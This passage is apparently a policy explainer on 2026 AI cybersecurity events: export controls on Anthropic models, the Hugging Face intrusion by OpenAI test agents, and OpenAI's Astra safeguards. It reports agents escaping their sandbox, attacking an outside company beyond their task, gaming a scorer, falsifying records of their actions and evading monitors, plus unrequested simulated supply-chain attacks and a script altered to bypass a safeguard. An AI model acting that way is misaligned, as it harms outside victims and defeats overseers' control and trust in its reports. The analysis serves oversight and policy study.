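Two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift it. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including the security entrepreneur Katie Moussouris, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security firm Sophos. By 16 June nearly 150 had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

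They argued that other leading models shared the weakness Amazon had found. They also called it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders "without a good reason when our adversaries are rapidly advancing" (letter quoted in Fortune, 2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

Many of the signatories worked for companies that sell security products, and some may have wanted to use the models in those products. But security researchers had been among Anthropic's harshest critics in November, when it reported the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so the company could not count on their support. The letter is good evidence that experienced defenders considered the order harmful, but weaker evidence about the bypass, because the signatories may not have known everything the government had seen.

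### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed offline, but it came back first because the government could control who used it.

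Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put the length of the standoff at 18 days. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 the next day, but some Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations and was still discussing access for the other American and international partners with the government. A day later, it announced that access to both models was back but did not mention those partners.

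Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so a developer repairing Ledgerline may get an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant both sets, the government's own testers had little reason to think Fable 5 was unusually easy to misuse before the new classifier was added.

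Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research and take part in the new clearinghouse. These promises were voluntary, but the government was keeping Anthropic's best product off the market while the company negotiated them. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on releases.

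Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure because weaker models gave the same results. An agreed scale might have helped in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how alarming the same report was.

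### Foreign misuse and time for defenders

The best argument for the order drew on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had blamed a Chinese state group for the GTG-1002 campaign, and it had held back the first Mythos model in April. When a credible partner then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, officials could reasonably fear that foreign spies would find it too. They could also reverse the order later, unlike the damage from a successful attack on a power company.

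Nationality is a poor indicator of whether someone will misuse a model. The order applied to a Canadian hospital's security team but not to an American criminal. It also relied on Anthropic's ability to identify foreigners, and spies are skilled at hiding their identities. A licence rule limited to customers linked to foreign militaries would have matched the stated risk better, though determined spies could have evaded that too.

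A delay can also give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools, but only if the defenders get them first, as they did under Project Glasswing. Between 12 and 26 June, defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, so the order delayed their work. For the next four days, approved American organisations had Mythos 5 and the public had neither model. This was closer to a head start, but four days is too short to repair much.

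The order probably helped security most by drawing Anthropic's attention to one bypass and speeding up the repair. Amazon and Anthropic could have done that privately through coordinated disclosure, as companies do with other flaws, unless Anthropic really had ignored the warning.

### Rivals and allies

Stamos and his co-signatories feared that Chinese models would catch up while American defenders went without. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5's return, and planned to publish its parameters for anyone to download. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the joint AISI and CAISI assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20 on average. It took over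 all of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

These results support both sides. American companies still had a clear lead to protect in building exploits. But an open-weight model could already take over a weakly defended network some of the time, and a licence requirement for Claude doesn't stop people from using Kimi. An 18-day interruption can't explain the Chinese progress, which would have happened anyway. But if Washington often withdrew American models at short notice, foreign customers would have more reason to choose models that nobody could switch off.

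The damage to allies' trust may outlast the interruption. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted an expert who expected the move to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national defence against hacking, and that allies now know Washington can withdraw it within days. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a fallback and share computing resources with their neighbours. Most of these countries could not afford to train their own frontier models.

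Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that the danger to allies is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins. Nobody seems to have measured whether any ally was less secure in June, or how many foreign customers changed suppliers. The loss of trust is plausible, but so far the claim rests on what experts and journalists expected.

### What each measure left behind

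The executive order placed no obligations on developers, and another president could revoke it on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. But it created a process for choosing which models to test and gave the main responsibility to the NSA, a large agency that will outlast any one model. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the scheme could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. That would be easier if the government published enough about the tests for Congress to see whether they worked.

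The licence order left no restriction in force, but Lutnick kept the power to impose one again. He based his decision to withdraw the controls on the department's view of the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He could use the same reasoning to restore them if he thought the risks had grown. Mayer Brown warned that this reasoning could also apply to other AI services that foreigners use over the internet. The firm suggested that the department could instead publish a technical threshold, so that every developer would know in advance what the department considered dangerous.

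The licence order also made the voluntary scheme look less voluntary, because it showed developers that the government could take a new model off the market on a Friday evening without first publishing its evidence. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI might have done this without the order, as it had worked with government testers since 2024. But a developer thinking of declining a review now has to consider that it might receive a letter like Anthropic's.

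## The Hugging Face intrusion and the other test incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Until then, people had mostly argued about what models could do on simulated networks and on copies of flawed software. The main exception was the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which human attackers chose the victims. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a developer's own test harmed a real company. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own.

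### An attacker nobody could name

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July, when it did not yet know who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a weekend intrusion by a system of AI agents that had taken many thousands of actions. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several passwords and keys that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

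To investigate the attack, the company's staff first gave records of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) explained that the intrusion seemed new because an agent system had carried out all of it instead of helping with single tasks. At that point, readers could reasonably suspect that a criminal or a spy was directing the agent.

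### OpenAI's admission

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on their own network. The next day they connected it to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July they told the public. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability. The models were working on the exploit-building benchmark ExploitGym, on machines that were supposed to have no direct internet access.

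Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

Other people in the industry wanted to know more. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before, and that the company was promising a technical report but had not given a date.

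OpenAI soon had to revise its first account, which had called the model "pre-release" and so suggested that a more powerful product was on its way. On 28 July it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and in August it described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also called its test environment "highly isolated", and did not mention in its July posts that some staff had seen agents get onto the internet in May.

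### What the August reports found

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presented the findings of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three had spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

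OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of one of several models, and intended to keep them apart. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service on the test network. Over about five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

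In July, OpenAI wrote that the models broke in to steal the test's answers, but METR later found that they seemed to focus more on how the automatic scorer worked. An ExploitGym task names a program and a flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved this way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

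Within hours, the agents used a shortcut to work out the hidden data. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the right flaw. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the data they already had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

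Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused and left. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only in small tests.

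METR's report is the best independent evidence of what the agents did, but METR worked under some restrictions. OpenAI chose the dates it could examine and could remove non-public information, although METR wrote that it had noted any important removals. The investigators couldn't run the prototype themselves, and they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the material. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also admitted that they made some drafting decisions partly because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stood by their conclusions.

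It does not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the evidence of the company's mistakes comes mainly from OpenAI itself:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
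- **4–7 July:** The agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing.
- **8 July:** Agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw, which nobody had known about.

OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags signs of danger, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods by studying this same incident.

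### Later disclosures and how long they took

Anthropic came forward next. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta had also come forward by 6 August, the date of a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

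Another case became public when The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk (2026). This is much less serious than taking over a server. The government apparently knew about it too, since Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations.

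| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's part in that break-in | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents' use of Hugging Face users' accounts in an unrelated test | 26 May | OpenAI, 26 August | 3 months |
| Claude models' breaches of three organisations | from April | Anthropic, 30 July | up to 4 months |
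| Meta model's hack of another company | – | Meta, by 6 August | – |
| Claude agents' visa applications | May to August | The New York Times, by 17 October | up to 5½ months |

OpenAI reported its own incident, but only after the victim had gone to the public and the police. Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs after the Hugging Face story had raised the question of whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. It is hard to know how many of these incidents would have become public without that story.

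OpenAI spoke about the break-in quickly once it understood what had happened, two days after the alert of 19 July. It was much slower to notice the break-in, which had ended six days before that alert. A three-day deadline for reporting incidents would have made little difference if it ran from 19 July, but it might have made a large one if it ran from the alert of 27 June.

The published cases are also a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, or to which company has the biggest problem. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. A company that searches its old test records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

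### Did the models go rogue?

Many headlines in July said the models had "gone rogue". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and the BBC both attributed the phrase to OpenAI, but the company's announcement did not contain it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) did not use it. Still, the phrase was not far from OpenAI's own description, which said its models were "hyperfocused" on the test and went "to extreme lengths". In an article published by her university, VUB, the Brussels professor Ann Dooms blames the company for encouraging people to treat the models as the main actors.

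Woodward and Rogoyski object that the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that the company had sidelined "very basic engineering practices", and that talk of autonomous models both excuses it and makes its product look powerful. Newport blamed the incident on "sloppiness". An article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, said that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement".

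Thallam (2026) made the same objection in November in the Lawfare article *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*. He argues that the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments and that years-old security standards could have prevented them. He writes that he doesn't know whether the claims about Mythos and its successors are true, but that the answer doesn't matter for making the world safer. He proposes a system for reporting incidents, which Congress could set up.

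OpenAI's own account supports much of this. Many test machines shared one password for the service that the agents took over, nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, and staff had let the test continue after an alert. Security engineers have long assumed that any single barrier may fail, so they put another one behind it. That precaution applies even to flaws like the ones the agents used, which OpenAI could not have patched in advance because nobody knew about them. OpenAI's report lists independent layers of security among the lessons of the incident.

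Some critics also suspected that the whole story was marketing. Platformer called this "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, and the company had not noticed for days. OpenAI arguably still described the embarrassing accident in flattering terms by referring to an "even more capable" model.

In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts that the models did not replace their assigned objective with a new one, but he calls the claim that they "didn't go rogue" "deeply misleading". METR's findings support him and are the best reply to the critics. OpenAI had asked each agent to attack a particular program, but once the agents were out, hundreds attacked an outside company instead, often after noting that this was beyond their task. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore go too far when they write that the models "did what they had been instructed to do".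 Newport is right that ExploitGym tests the ability to break into software, but that doesn't make an outside company's computers part of the test.

Suppose the maker of Ledgerline, the fictional billing program, hires a tester to attack a copy of it in a locked room. She can't break into the program, so she picks the lock on the door and burgles another company, hoping to learn how her boss will grade her. Her employer should have had a better lock and a guard. It should also find out why she did it before sending her to work in a hospital, where she will have keys.

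The comparison doesn't require the models to have human motives. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. "Rogue" suggests malice or rebellion, and there is no good evidence of either. It is worrying that agents pursuing a test score could cause this much damage.

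Human decisions also influenced the agents' behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were supposed to leave alone, and some received rewards afterwards, which can make such behaviour more common. OpenAI is therefore accountable for how it trained the model as well as how it contained it. Better test machines would fix only the containment problem, and customers use agents outside test machines, often with access to the internet and real accounts.

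OpenAI's best evidence that customers face a smaller risk is an experiment it ran after the incident. It repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of ChatGPT, its public chatbot, and found that the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and attackers who run an open-weight model can leave out any protective instructions.

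### Pauses and new rules for testing

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Axios reported on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks. The largest planned run was still on hold when the technical report came out on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted it two days later. The company used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems, and moved staff to security and safety work. It said this had caused significant costs and delays, but published no figures.

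The changes to testing could last longer than the pause. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who may halt a test and who may approve restarting it.

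This monitoring works only as long as models write down what they are doing. METR saw the agents try to falsify records of their actions but saw no attempt to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI can't count on every future model to leave its reasoning undisguised.

A second pause followed within a month of the August reports. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press linked this pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

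The September incident shows that the controls still had gaps, but OpenAI seems to have responded much faster than in June, when its agents stayed active for a week after an alert.

Anthropic also cut back. It wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting the tests reduces the chance of another accident, but outsiders also learn less about what the models can do.

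All of these pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI did roughly this in August, but OpenAI set the scope itself, and no law required it to give outside researchers access.

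### The official inquiries

In late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the break-in. Axios reported that attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into the break-in. These inquiries could reveal what METR had no mandate to examine, such as who knew about the message board in May and why the test continued in June.

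An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The disclosure may still have changed what the commission asks about.

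It is unclear whether any of these inquiries had produced a result by December. A subpoena or a request to keep documents is an early step, and investigators often take many months to decide whether anyone broke the law. The liability question is also fairly new, because OpenAI caused the damage unintentionally, through software that acted outside its instructions.

President Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force on AI policy on 4 October. On 17 October, Clayton said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The task force is considering mandatory incident reports, among other measures. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations.

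## OpenAI's danger rating and restricted access for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model called Astra might have reached the top hacking level on the company's own danger scale. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, though Astra was not involved. The company confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, and two days later it began releasing the model with its strongest hacking abilities blocked for most users.

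In an announcement like this, the developer warns the public that a model is dangerous, describes the safeguards it has added, and concludes that the model is now safe enough to sell. OpenAI wrote the danger scale, ran most of the tests, built the safeguards and decided that they were good enough.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy on "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two danger levels for hacking:

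| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires of itself |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Without human help, build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development too; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

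A hardened system has extra protections against attack, which Ledgerline, the invented billing program, lacks. A model that could find flaws like Ledgerline's missing check and exploit them at many hospitals would probably rate High. To rate Critical, it would have to find and exploit flaws in many systems whose makers have spent years defending them, such as an up-to-date browser.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about each model, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" because it only requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI had no standard for Critical in 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

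### From High to Critical in seven months

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. According to its system card, the rating was a precaution. OpenAI also gave a High rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began running software tools to monitor every use of the model, and promised to let government agencies test it.

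That was less than the full halt the framework seems to call for. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads were still paused but others met the new rules and were running. OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yet rated the model Critical, and that the new rules were the missing standard. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework first, and on 18 August it still described the update as a future step. Two weeks later, it rated the model Critical under the old definitions, without a new version of the framework.

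### What the rating was based on

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the rating, reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI doubted this result because Astra might have seen the old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on it and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

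The strongest evidence came from two long experiments described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and told it to break in, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra got through the browser's defences in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. They asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In the other experiment, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

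The 1 September announcement did not mention the weaker copy of the browser. This matters less than the missing sandbox in Anthropic's Firefox test, because Astra later hacked the version that people use.

The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems but none in the hardest category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. According to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's own results, because OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helper agents in its experiments and Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened".

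Still, the Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI gave detailed examples for only one browser and one operating system. The rating looks like a cautious judgement rather than a measurement. A company that wanted to avoid the extra work could have defended a lower rating.

### How the safeguards work

OpenAI combined four kinds of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

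For the first layer, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, including ones that disguise their purpose. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The requests came from attacker programs that had practised on older models, so the comparison favours Astra. OpenAI also switched off the other layers for this test, so neither figure measures how often attacks get through in practice.

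Classifiers form a second layer. Some monitor the model's internal patterns as it writes and can hold back an answer while another program checks it. Others send conversations about hacking to a slower model, which blocks the dangerous answers. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers risky.

A separate monitor looks for misbehaviour that no user requested. It reads Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or stop a task. But it runs alongside the task, so harm can occur before it steps in, and on some developer connections it can only send an alert. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI took this seriously but pointed out that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor when nobody was pushing it to.

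The last layer is vetted access: a small group of testers got Astra's advanced hacking functions first, and approved defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for an exploit that proves a flaw is real when users had ordinary access, and 92% when they had Daybreak Blue access. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

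An engineer at Ledgerline could therefore ask the public version to review the billing code, but would probably be refused a working exploit to convince a sceptical manager. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt work unrelated to security. OpenAI said it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

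### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

OpenAI presented Astra as its best-behaved model. To check whether it would repeat the Hugging Face break-in, the company built a test with very hard hacking tasks and tempting targets nearby that the model was supposed to leave alone. Astra never went after those targets, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol without the production safeguards did so in 56% of runs (48% according to OpenAI's launch page two days later).

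On 28 September AISI reported a much worse result, which The Next Web covered in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with a product or component to reach the people who use it. In a full simulation, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for it and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The simulated victims were open-source maintainers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

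AISI's result shows that Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not carry over to a different situation. OpenAI had designed its test around the last accident, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to respect limits in general. On 9 September, before AISI's result came out, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable elsewhere.

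AISI got the 29.2% figure with the classifiers switched off, which testers do to measure a model's underlying ability. It had done the same in a July test that OpenAI describes. The public version has the classifiers and the separate monitor, and it may differ from the version AISI tested, so the figure does not show how often the public version attacks someone during its tasks. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from willingness and how much from skill, because a weaker model might start the same attack and fail to finish it.

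The safeguards might have stopped most of these attacks or only a few. To find out, AISI would need to rerun the simulation on the public version with all safeguards switched on.

OpenAI's figures for everyday work are more reassuring. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Socket, which sells security for open-source software, the flagged cases included Astra using a password-like credential to read Slack messages and altering a script to get around a safeguard.

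### Do companies keep these promises?

Anthropic had already weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

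A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while others continue, a less careful company will have the best model. But a competitor is nearly always close behind, so a promise with this exception may never apply.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that loosening would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than simply citing competition, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It did not invoke this exception when it announced Astra's rating.

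In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters. This is the best evidence that a company will hold back a release, and it is more convincing than a new policy document because it delayed a product OpenAI could have sold.

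The written promise may not have caused OpenAI's restraint. The company had just paused training for the second time that summer, and state attorneys general and a senator were asking about the Hugging Face break-in. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would also have been commercially reckless. We don't know what OpenAI would do after a year without such incidents, with a rival about to overtake it.

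Anthropic is hard to judge by its policies alone. It dropped its pledge in February but withheld Mythos in April. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI as more cautious than Anthropic, which replied that its commitment to safety hadn't changed. Both companies showed restraint when their managers thought a particular model called for it. A written commitment is still useful because outsiders can compare it with what the company does, but only if the company doesn't rewrite it whenever the comparison would make it look bad.

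The law may make some of these promises harder to drop. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its safety practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU.

### Does a head start help?

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on restricted models because hacking ability belongs to a whole system, including the tools, instructions and checking programs around the model. The researchers built such a system around a very small model, and it found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the specially made parts, the same model triggered none of them. An attacker with good tools can therefore get more out of a weaker model than a government would expect from the model's own test scores.

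The experiment used planted flaws in a single program, so it doesn't show that a small model can replace Astra in attacking a real browser. Riegler and colleagues call restrictions necessary but not sufficient, and want whoever builds and controls the system around a model to have a duty to assess what that system can do. The EU's AI Act has no clear category for that person.

Restricting one company's model also gives defenders only as much time as that company's competitors need to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and by July a Chinese open-weight model could sometimes take over AISI's simulated company network.

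The reply is that even a short head start is valuable for defenders, because an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to repair the flaw and then wait for people to install the patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a mathematical game. An AI company first decides when each side gets its new model. The attacker and defender then work through their steps, and their chance of success at each one depends on the model they have.

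Once the attacker has an exploit, the damage in each round is *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage if nobody has installed the patch and *c* is the share of users who have. Suppose an attack on Ledgerline would cost hospitals $1 million a week with no patch, and another 10% of hospitals install the patch each week after its release. If attackers are ready before the release, they do $1 million of damage a week until the patch comes out. If they are ready four weeks after the release, 40% of hospitals have installed the patch, so they do $600,000 of damage in the first week. Ten weeks after the release, they do no damage because every hospital has installed it.

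In this game, giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help the defender and can make things worse. Keeping it from both leaves their race unchanged. The defender gains from a period of sole access, and the company has to weigh that gain against the income it loses by waiting.

The conclusion is sensible, but the numbers behind it are uncertain. Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate what each model can do, and their game has only one AI company. A rival that releases a similar model early would close the gap, which is what the critics expect.

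The benefit of early access depends heavily on who gets it and how fast their users update. A head start of a few months can help a great deal when a company fixes its own software and sends out updates automatically, as Mozilla did with the Firefox flaws it found using Mythos, but it does little for a hospital that takes a year to install a patch. If only 2% of hospitals updated Ledgerline each week, a ten-week head start would protect a fifth of them.

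OpenAI also protected defenders differently with Astra than Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic kept the whole model from the public in April, so an attacker would have needed to steal it or get into a partner's account. OpenAI sold Astra to the public but blocked some of its abilities, so a good enough jailbreak could unlock those abilities. OpenAI wrote in the system card that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make them slow and difficult to find. Ordinary customers got a useful product sooner this way, but defenders keep their head start only as long as the safeguards work.

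### A calmer press

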